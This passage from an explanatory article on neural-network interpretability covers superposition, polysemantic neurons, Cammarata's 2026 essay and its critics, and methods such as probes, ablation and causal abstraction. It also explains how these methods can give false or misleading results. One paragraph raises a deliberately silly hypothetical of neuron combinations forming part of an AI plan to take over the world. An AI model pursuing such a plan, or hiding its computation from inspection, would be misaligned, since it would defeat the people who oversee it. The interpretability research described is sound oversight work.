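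These mistakes matter little if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, and always at full strength. Two or more then coincide in about one input in 1,000, and the network still identifies them correctly in about half of those cases, when they are neighbours. A network that kept two features and ignored the other three would miss a feature in about 3% of inputs. If each feature were present half the time, two or more would coincide in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would be a bad choice. Elhage and colleagues found that their trained networks kept two features when features were common and all five when they were rare.

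Someone labelling neurons would see that the first hidden number is positive for features 1, 2 and 5 and negative for 3 and 4, but the features in each group may have nothing in common. Rotating the whole pentagon would leave every overlap and every output unchanged, but each hidden number would mix the features differently. The grouping would therefore be an accident of the pentagon's orientation, and studying it harder wouldn't help. This is why many researchers stopped labelling neurons and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features.

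The toy model assumes that a feature is a single direction and that activations are the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. According to a later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, this definition conflated two claims. One was that features are fundamentally one-dimensional, which might not be true of every feature.

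### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one explanation for the polysemanticity that researchers observe. Even when interest in superposition was at its height, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic called it only "one potential cause" in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it stores no more features than it has neurons. Suppose it has two features, a and b, and two neurons that compute a + b and a − b. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The next layer can still recover a by adding the two activations and halving the result.

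A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer has missed what its inputs have in common. So the cat-and-car neuron was evidence of superposition only if cats and cars had nothing in common that the network could use, and the toy model couldn't show whether that was true. It showed that superposition is a sensible way to store sparse features in a small space, but not that InceptionV1 stores its features this way.

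### Neurons that act together

Non-linear interaction is a different problem that would remain even if every neuron had a single clear meaning. In Network A, which computes exclusive-or, switching on x1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if x2 is off and lowers it from 1 to 0 if x2 is on. The effect of x1 on the output therefore can't be described without mentioning x2.

A network of ReLU neurons behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs as long as the same neurons stay above zero, so an analyst can calculate exactly how much each input contributed to a particular output. But with 20 neurons, there can be up to about a million combinations of which are above zero and which are not, and each combination can have a different weighted sum. The analyst's findings about one photograph may therefore not hold for another.

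Even so, non-linearity alone doesn't make a network opaque, since Network A is non-linear and one sentence describes its procedure.

### Concepts without a name

A network might also sort its inputs in ways for which people have no word. Arthur Samuel's checkers program had a term that measured how pieces were spread about a diagonal, and human players had no name for that. This could defeat a researcher who expects to describe a set of photographs with a noun, but it is less of an obstacle for one willing to write a phrase. The AI newsletter thezvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron that tracks the sense of being proved right when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative, which most readers will recognise even though English has no word for it.

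Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was a case of this. He had seen its grid of images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what they might all have in common, and he decided it was a V shape. Cat faces and the fronts of cars both taper to a point. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. The Hindustan Times adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

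These extra cases support the new label, because "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect the neuron to respond to flames or pool tables. The new label doesn't fit perfectly, since the 2020 description also included cat legs, which are less obviously V-shaped, but the neuron no longer seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of subjects.

### Cammarata's essay

Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition, which he had helped to produce as a co-author of *Zoom In*. He calls the piece "an informal research essay and working hypothesis", and it covers image models, language models and the future of interpretability.

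He works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reported in February that investors had valued the company at $1.25 billion. Goodfire hopes to let people understand, debug and design AI like written software, so it has a commercial interest in the essay's conclusion. The conclusion may still be right, but this interest makes tests by outsiders more valuable.

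*Zoom In* also presented a circuit, which Cammarata and Olah had found in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread its information over a group of dog neurons in the next layer. Researchers took it as an example of superposition in a real network, with the dog neurons also carrying information about cars that later neurons could recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads out that combination of dog neurons, so no car information was hidden there. He adds that he never saw another such circuit and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another of the right shape.

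He proposes that neurons usually come to have several meanings through a process he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function, and related functions branch off from it during training. One language neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated. Recursive generalization groups things because the network treats them as similar, unlike superposition, which would group unrelated things because they rarely interfere with each other.

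When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. For his main experiment, Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements that other engineers had developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, so his newer tools for examining neurons can't account for the whole difference.

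He also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. With superposition, a smaller network should pack more unrelated features into each neuron, but he found that the neurons in small versions covered broader concepts. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular cars. This is good evidence against superposition in this family of image models, as long as other people would agree with his judgements about what the neurons mean. Language models, however, have to store many rare facts, and the toy model predicts superposition under those conditions.

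These judgements are risky because a determined person can often find something that a set of examples has in common. Cammarata carefully investigated a neuron in a leading language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses. When he decoded the addresses he found "pr" words, and the Bengali made sense once he translated it. A label is much more convincing if it also predicts which new examples will activate the neuron.

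### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

The essay's most widely repeated figures are about language models. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In what he calls preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two poles, one for each sign. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

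The figures of 1.7% and 90% come from different models and count different things, so they do not show that the share of understandable neurons rose from one to the other in three years. If a neuron responds to pointed shapes when positive and round ones when negative, counting the positive and negative poles separately gives two clean results, while counting the neuron as a whole might give a mixture.

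The 2023 project and the new audits also use different criteria. Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes how OpenAI used GPT-4 in the 2023 project to explain neurons in its much older GPT-2. GPT-4 saw lists of tokens with their activations and wrote a short description of each neuron. A model then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations. The new audits check whether a neuron has one main function, and allow for minor related ones.

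How well a label describes a neuron can depend greatly on how weak activations are counted, even when every count is correct. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the Titanic that also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 10 on 20 tokens about the Titanic and an activation of 1 on 2,000 tokens about other voyages. An auditor who looks only at the strongest activations finds a neuron about the Titanic. One who counts every active token finds that 1% of them are about the Titanic. One who weights the tokens by activation strength finds that the Titanic accounts for 9% of the total activation.

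Cammarata says that the share depends on where the auditor sets the threshold and what counts as one thing. In the sets he has examined more closely, about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when he considers strong activations, though he notes that these samples are relatively small. He included the numbers partly because early reviewers wanted a rough figure, and he warns against treating them as precise.

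The closest thing to a fair comparison uses GPT-2 XL again. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in the model have one main meaning. By Hoeffding's bound, the 95% margin of error for 500 neurons is about 6 percentage points, so sampling error can't account for the rise from 1.7% to 70%. The model hasn't changed since 2023, which leaves better tools and a more lenient criterion as explanations. We can't tell from the two percentages how much each contributed, but a team could find out by scoring the same 500 neurons with the new tools and the old criterion.

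In the 2023 paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored neurons on a scale with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. But the model was small and had one layer, and it was never clear that its neurons were typical of those in larger models.

### What other researchers made of it

Reactions to the essay ranged from delight to irritation. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that the day it was published might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, but in a longer response, *The Beauty of Something Grown* in Hyperdimensional, he acknowledged that Cammarata "may well not be right". The newsletter thezvi called the essay solid work that some readers had overhyped, and quoted an observer who noticed that people outside interpretability were the most excited.

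Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he found the essay's definition of a single meaning too loose and thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He and Cammarata disagree about where one concept ends and another begins, and Cammarata has already said that the percentages depend on that boundary. Cammarata thinks the exact boundary matters less than why things share a neuron. That answer is adequate for deciding whether networks mix concepts arbitrarily, but less useful to someone who needs to know every circumstance in which a neuron will be active.

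Nanda's other objection is harder to answer. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that people may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. The newspaper suggests that a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. The example is deliberately silly, but GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a label for each neuron doesn't show which pairs matter.

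*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports two blunter responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

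Potts's description fits the claims about what interpretability might soon achieve better than it fits the retrained image models. Cammarata himself calls those claims highly speculative. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because Cammarata is counting neurons with a recognisable subject, and knowing a neuron's subject may be a very small part of knowing how a model works. Cammarata has since acknowledged that some people took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

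### The companion paper and an outside test

In November 2026, Cammarata's Goodfire colleague Curt Tigges and coauthors released the promised technical paper, "Neurons as an Interpretable Basis". The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) describes the paper in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, and also ran its own tests.

The Goodfire researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and one shared expert processes every token. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed about 92% of those neurons' activations but raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They left the shared expert untouched, and when inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the share of neurons kept rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

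The outside group then applied the same limit, a 2.9% rise in loss, to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed per token. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed still went up, because larger models have so many more neurons.

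| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model uses 286,000 neurons for a single token, and reading their labels at one per second would take more than three days. Most of these neurons may be irrelevant to any particular question. The group credits Transluce, another research organisation, with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and still match what the network computes. But a small circuit explains one behaviour, while the table measures what the model needs for its predictions in general.

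The group also found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models seemed selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When they grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, and they caution that its router behaves differently.

None of these experiments tests whether 90% of neuron poles have one main function. A network could use few neurons per token even if each neuron had several unrelated meanings. When inneratom-ai posted its results on 28 November, it said it would next test the 90% claim with a labelling study.

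Other work indirectly supports reading neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a few items at a time from a learned dictionary. Researchers built such dictionaries because they expected neurons to be too tangled to read, but many of the dictionary items turned out to be near copies of single neurons. For these items, the matching neuron's activation predicted whether the item would be active, with a median AUC of at least 0.977. The figure covers only these items, so it doesn't show that the others were unnecessary.

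Another possibility is that superposition occurs somewhere other than in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, which links the parts of a transformer, but not in the neurons of the feed-forward layers. One reason is that the residual stream needs much more compression. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but its residual stream has only 1,600 numbers for each token, so the neurons can't each write to a separate number. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worth it. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons even if the signals passing between them overlap, much like the features in the pentagon.

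### What a full set of labels would leave out

Suppose that researchers do label every neuron, and that every label is correct. The exclusive-or network shows why they might still not know the procedure. Network A's two hidden neurons have perfect labels, because h1 is the number of inputs that are on and h2 shows whether both are on. Here are three networks that share these neurons exactly:

output = h1 − 2·h2 (exclusive-or)
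output = h1 − h2 (on if either input is on)
output = h2 (on only if both inputs are on)

A list of labels would be identical for all three, even though they compute different things, because a label that describes what activates a neuron doesn't include how the network uses it. The same problem arises with Cammarata's Titanic neuron in a language model. Some of its activations looked unrelated to the Titanic because the tool used only the preceding text, and the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next.

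Labels for neurons also leave out the attention heads, which have no neurons of this kind. Even a correct label may be incomplete. For example, "V shape" doesn't specify how sharp the V has to be, or how the neuron responds when a photograph contains both a V and a circle.

Labels would still help a great deal. *Calibrated concept profiles* points out that researchers who read neurons directly can remove a neuron from the model to test what it does. With Network A, anyone who knows the two labels can see the whole procedure from the two output weights, 1 and −2. But a neuron in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 output weights, which add its result to the same 1,600 numbers that all the other neurons write to. To know what its activation does, a researcher has to find out which later parts of the model use that result, and what else had been added to those numbers by then.

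## What counts as knowing how a network does something

A label on a neuron is a claim about when the neuron is active. Explaining how a network does something takes more evidence, and researchers rely on four main kinds. From weakest to strongest, they show that a property can be read from the activations, that changing an activation changes the output as predicted, that a small part of the network reproduces the behaviour on its own, or that a stated algorithm still matches the network when researchers swap its intermediate values.

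### Reading a property from the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To find out whether a language model represents the sentiment of film reviews, they collect its activations on reviews labelled positive or negative, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe classifies the remaining reviews accurately, the activations contain information about sentiment.

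The network may not use that information. In Network B, the hidden neuron g1 is active when only the first input is on, and g2 when only the second is. When exactly one input is on, a probe that compares g1 and g2 always identifies which one. But the output is the sum of g1 and g2, which is 1 either way. The probe's result is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the output depends on which input is on.

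A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis didn't correct for running so many tests at once. Similarly, in the 2025 paper, a simple probe of BERT, a language model, predicted the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews better than chance, even though the model's weights were random. A network with random weights still preserves some information about the words in its input, so the probe could probably pick up on words like "dreadful". The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. For probes, this comparison removed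 some false findings and made other effects look much smaller.

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that the result also depends on how expressive the probe is. A probe with its own hidden layer could compute exclusive-or directly from x1 and x2, before the network had computed anything.

### Changing an activation

An intervention tests whether the network uses what a probe has found. Swapping the values of g1 and g2 in Network B doesn't change the output, so the network doesn't use the information about which input was on. In Network A, whose output is h1 − 2·h2, the input (1,1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Changing h2 to 0 raises the output from 0 to 2, as we would predict if h2 cancels the count. Correctly predicting the new output is much better evidence for an explanation than finding that the network stops working after a change, since damage to almost any part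 of a system can do that.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. Suppose a network contains two copies of Network A and outputs the larger of their answers. Removing either copy leaves every exclusive-or answer unchanged, even though both copies were computing exclusive-or. Similarly, when researchers remove the attention heads that normally do a job in a language model, other heads sometimes take over.

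### A circuit on its own

Researchers judge a circuit, the part of a network that supposedly carries out a task, by three criteria:

- A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole network on the task when the rest of the network is removed.
- It is complete if it contains everything the network uses for the task, including any backups.
- It is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary. In the strict sense, this means that no smaller part of it would also be faithful.

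In the network with two copies, one copy is faithful and minimal but not complete, because deleting h1 from it breaks the circuit but leaves the whole network's answers correct. The two copies together are complete but not minimal, because either is enough on its own. When a network has backups, there may be no circuit that satisfies all three criteria in their strict form.

To measure faithfulness, researchers also have to decide what number to put in place of each component they remove, because the later parts of the network still need an input from it. Replacing an activation to remove its effect is called ablation. Suppose someone claims that h1 alone is the circuit in Network A. If researchers set h2 to zero, the network gets three of the four exclusive-or inputs right. If they set it to 0.25, its average over the four inputs, the network gets none exactly right. If they set it to 1,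 its value on the input (1,1), the network gets one right. Researchers use all three kinds of ablation.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much these choices matter for a well-known circuit in GPT-2. Its task is to finish sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The researchers who found the circuit measured the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John". When they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations from sentences containing three different names, 87% of the gap remained.

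Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, the scores rose substantially. In the version of the test closest to the original researchers' claim about the circuit, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. The scores fell when they replaced activations with those from a single other sentence instead of an average, or when they ablated at every position in the text. Seven earlier studies they reviewed had each used a different method.

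The score even depends on whether researchers average the gaps before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100%. Dividing first gives 75% for the first sentence and 200% for the second, which average 137.5%. The original researchers averaged the gaps first, so errors in opposite directions could cancel. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual sentences varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

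Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of from training. For each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". The only information the model uses from one of its connections is the position of each token. Replacing that connection's value with zero destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. But replacing it with the value from another text leaves the positions unchanged, so the connection isn't needed. An earlier study had used zeros to decide which circuit was correct and values from another text to search for it, and its three search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used values from another text for both, all three methods found exactly the correct circuit.

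### Matching an algorithm

A faithful circuit tells us where a computation happens, but not what it is. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, in which researchers state an algorithm, say which part of the network holds each of its intermediate values, and check whether the two respond alike to the same changes. The basic step is an interchange:

1. Run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activation that is supposed to hold a certain value.
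2. Run it on another input, called the base, but replace that activation with the recorded one.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

If the outputs match for every swap and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Two algorithms that solve exclusive-or are candidate explanations of Network A, in the version that replaces a negative output with zero. The counting algorithm counts the inputs that are on, subtracts 2 if both are, and replaces a negative result with zero. The gate algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second false. h1 is supposed to hold the count in the counting algorithm and whether at least one input is on in the gate algorithm. In both, h2 is supposed to indicate whether both inputs are on.

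| Base | Source | Neuron swapped | Network A | Counting | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 1) | h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | h2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | h1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Four bases, four sources and two neurons give 32 possible swaps. The counting algorithm matches all of them, as expected, because it is the network's formula in words. The gate algorithm matches only 26, because it treats h1 as a yes-or-no value, while the network also uses the difference between 1 and 2. The method also distinguishes between the two networks, which their scores on exclusive-or could not do. Network B can't be counting, because (0,0) and (1,1) give it identical hidden activations, so no part of its hidden layer could hold the count.

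Whether a description is correct still depends on how closely the outputs have to agree. If every output above zero counts as 1, the gate algorithm matches all 32 swaps too. Both descriptions are then correct, though one gives less detail.

The result also depends on how freely researchers may match values to activations. In this example each value had its own neuron, but in a large network a value might be spread over thousands of neurons, and researchers may train a second model to find it. If that model is flexible enough, it can compute the values itself instead of finding them in the network, much as a probe with a hidden layer can compute exclusive-or. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that causal abstraction methods can find explanations even in random networks.

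### When several explanations pass

Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if the available observations can't determine its value. Méloux and colleagues found that explanations can have the same problem. In their network with six hidden neurons, two different procedures passed the interchange test, each in several places. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of this problem. With a probe, many classifiers may fit the same data, and restricting which ones are allowed helps. With an intervention, the network may have several mechanisms, each enough to produce the behaviour, as with the two copies of Network A. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't necessarily give the right one in that case, because the copies are equally simple. Researchers then have to run further tests, such as disabling both copies at once.

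In 2026 several groups tested whether the problem extends beyond toy networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents a proof that a network can contain several circuits that overlap very little and are all faithful to the same task. The proof depends on the number of possible circuits. Suppose 40 connections each add between 0 and 1 to the score for an answer. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to choose some of them, but only about 40,000 possible totals when rounded to the nearest thousandth, so on average more than 27 million choices share each total. If the network prefers one answer by a clear margin, even choices with slightly different totals lead to the same answer. The proof shows that such circuits exist but doesn't show that the network relies on any particular one.

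*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that the problem persists in Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But the different circuits it found implemented the same function, which would make the problem much less serious. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis in ways that researchers could reasonably defend, and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The two results don't contradict each other, since they concern different circuits, but we can't assume that alternative circuits are harmless without testing them.

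*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons in language models from three families and tested every subset of each group on questions in ordinary language. Alternative explanations were common for low-confidence answers and less common for high-confidence ones. So the number of explanations that pass may depend on the question, even within a single model.

### Testing the methods on a computer chip

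Researchers can test whether a method discovers how something works by trying it on a system that people already understand. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed something like this in 2002, when he asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells his example, in which an engineer would trace the wiring, while the biologist would take a hundred radios, snip a transistor out of each and record how the sound changed.

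Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, carried out the experiment on a simulated MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied, which act as switches, and enthusiasts had already reconstructed every connection between them. They ran the start of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, on the simulated chip and recorded the activity of every transistor.

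Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers), and fetches the next one. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to that description.

| Method | What it returned | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as transistors that hold a value | There is only one physical type, and the sorting doesn't show how the groups compute anything |
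| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | They do general jobs such as addition |
| Comparing each transistor with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that followed brightness closely | The ones examined don't control brightness directly |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms resembling brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
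| Using past activity in one region to predict another | Some real influences between parts | It missed one obvious influence and reported another that didn't exist |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that followed the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | The cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions |

The second method is closest to ablation. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from drawing their first picture. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for just one. A researcher might call one of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", but Jonas and Kording knew what the transistors did, so they could see that the label was wrong. They think the method would have taught them more if the chip had been doing a single kind of calculation.

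One can object that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain or a trained network, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge many differences. For instance, a small team designed the chip in a few years, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording answer that several of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, because it is small and perfectly predictable, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect the same methods to do better on brains.

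A stronger version of the objection applies to trained networks. The chip is general-purpose, and everything specific to *Donkey Kong* is in the game's program, which is stored in memory outside the chip. We shouldn't expect any transistor to be specific to the game. A trained network has no separate program, and its neurons can specialise in particular subjects, so a method that misleads researchers about the chip might work better on a network. The study shows that methods can return convincing results that explain very little, but not how often this happens with trained networks. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), as its title indicates, tests such methods on artificial networks. Transformers built from known programs, like the one that counts "x"s, could also be used to test the methods, although these transformers may be tidier than any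 trained network.

The chip study is also more informative about finding a hypothesis than about testing one. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Someone who suspected that a group of transistors was an adder could test this with an interchange, swapping in a number from another calculation and predicting the new sum.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

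A network with 100 neurons has about 10^30 subsets of neurons. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether there is a much faster way for networks made of ordinary layers of neurons.

Finding a circuit in a neural network is NP-hard for many kinds of circuit, including a circuit below a given size that reproduces the network's output on a single input. No known method solves any NP-hard problem correctly every time in a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The difficulty remains even if the network has only a few layers or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

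Finding a circuit that works on every input is harder still. Anyone can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but checking it on all inputs may require searching for one on which it fails. For example, Network A has h2 = 0 on the input (1,0), so h1 alone is a faithful circuit there, but it gives the wrong answer on (1,1). Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between one input and all inputs partly explains why some circuits look faithful on the data that researchers used to find them and fail elsewhere. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses this kind of failure with guarantees that a circuit is stable, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also pursues circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

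Some less ambitious searches are fast. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal would change that output. To find one, someone can delete a network's neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last deletion still works, and it needs the last neuron deleted. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may contain many other neurons it doesn't need. A popular automatic method works in much the same way, removing each component in turn if the behaviour barely changes without it, so Adolfi and colleagues expect it to find quasi-minimal circuits more readily than minimal ones. Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another are also easy to find.

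None of this shows that trained networks are inexplicable. The hardness results are about methods that must work for every network, including ones whose weights someone has chosen to make the search as hard as possible. Trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Many NP-hard problems are also manageable in practice. Finding a small circuit for one input can be translated into a standard problem in logic, and existing programs can solve many large examples of that problem. Adolfi and colleagues say that their results should not paralyse the field, though they think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack structure that would make the general search easy.

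The proofs also concern a particular goal, which is finding a network's smallest circuit. Someone can explain a network without finding that circuit, just as a mathematician can understand a theorem without having its shortest proof. A researcher who does find it may still not know what it computes.

### Understanding how the network was made

Another response is to look for understanding in the code that defines and trains a network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the architecture, the loss that training reduces and the rule for updating the weights. People understand it, teach it to students and use it to build new systems. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that, for now, this is the best understanding of a network that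 anyone has.

Their argument depends on whether the trained network has a short description. Three rules are enough to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and a small set would leave out a great deal. Recognising objects may be like Go in this respect, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, which nobody could work out from a general principle. A network that matches this knowledge for thousands of objects has to store the facts somewhere.

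However, the procedure for using a long list of facts can be short. If a network looked up every fact about balloons and bicycles in the same way, a researcher could describe the method without listing the facts. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may one day find a compact language for describing trained networks. They say that engineers with a useful language of this kind could write a powerful network directly, without training it. Almost no explanation of a network has met that standard. It is stricter than passing an interchange test because it requires people to build the network's abilities themselves.

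If we know the architecture, loss and learning rule, we know how to produce a network that can do a task. This knowledge also helps us change the design or train a network for a different task. But we still don't know how a particular trained network does the task, since the same architecture, loss and learning rule can produce either Network A or Network B.

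## Small networks whose procedure has been worked out

For a few small networks, researchers have worked out how one particular set of weights does its task. The best-known case is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and roughly 226,000 weights on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They reconstructed the network's procedure from its weights and activations.

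### Addition on a circle

A clock adds modulo 12. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hand passes twelve and keeps turning. The network does something similar on a circle with 113 positions, representing each position by the cosine and sine of its angle. The same procedure takes four steps to compute 5 + 4 modulo 7, which equals 2, on a circle with seven positions spaced w = 360°/7, or about 51.4°, apart.

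1. Place both numbers on the circle. The number 5 is at 257°, which has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97. The number 4 is at 206°, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43.
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)
```

   The results are −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 103°, which is the position of 2.

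3. Score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. This score equals cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc). For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change, so the weights can store them and the step is only a weighted sum.
4. Repeat this at other frequencies and add up the scores. At frequency k, the angle w is k times as large.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
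|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

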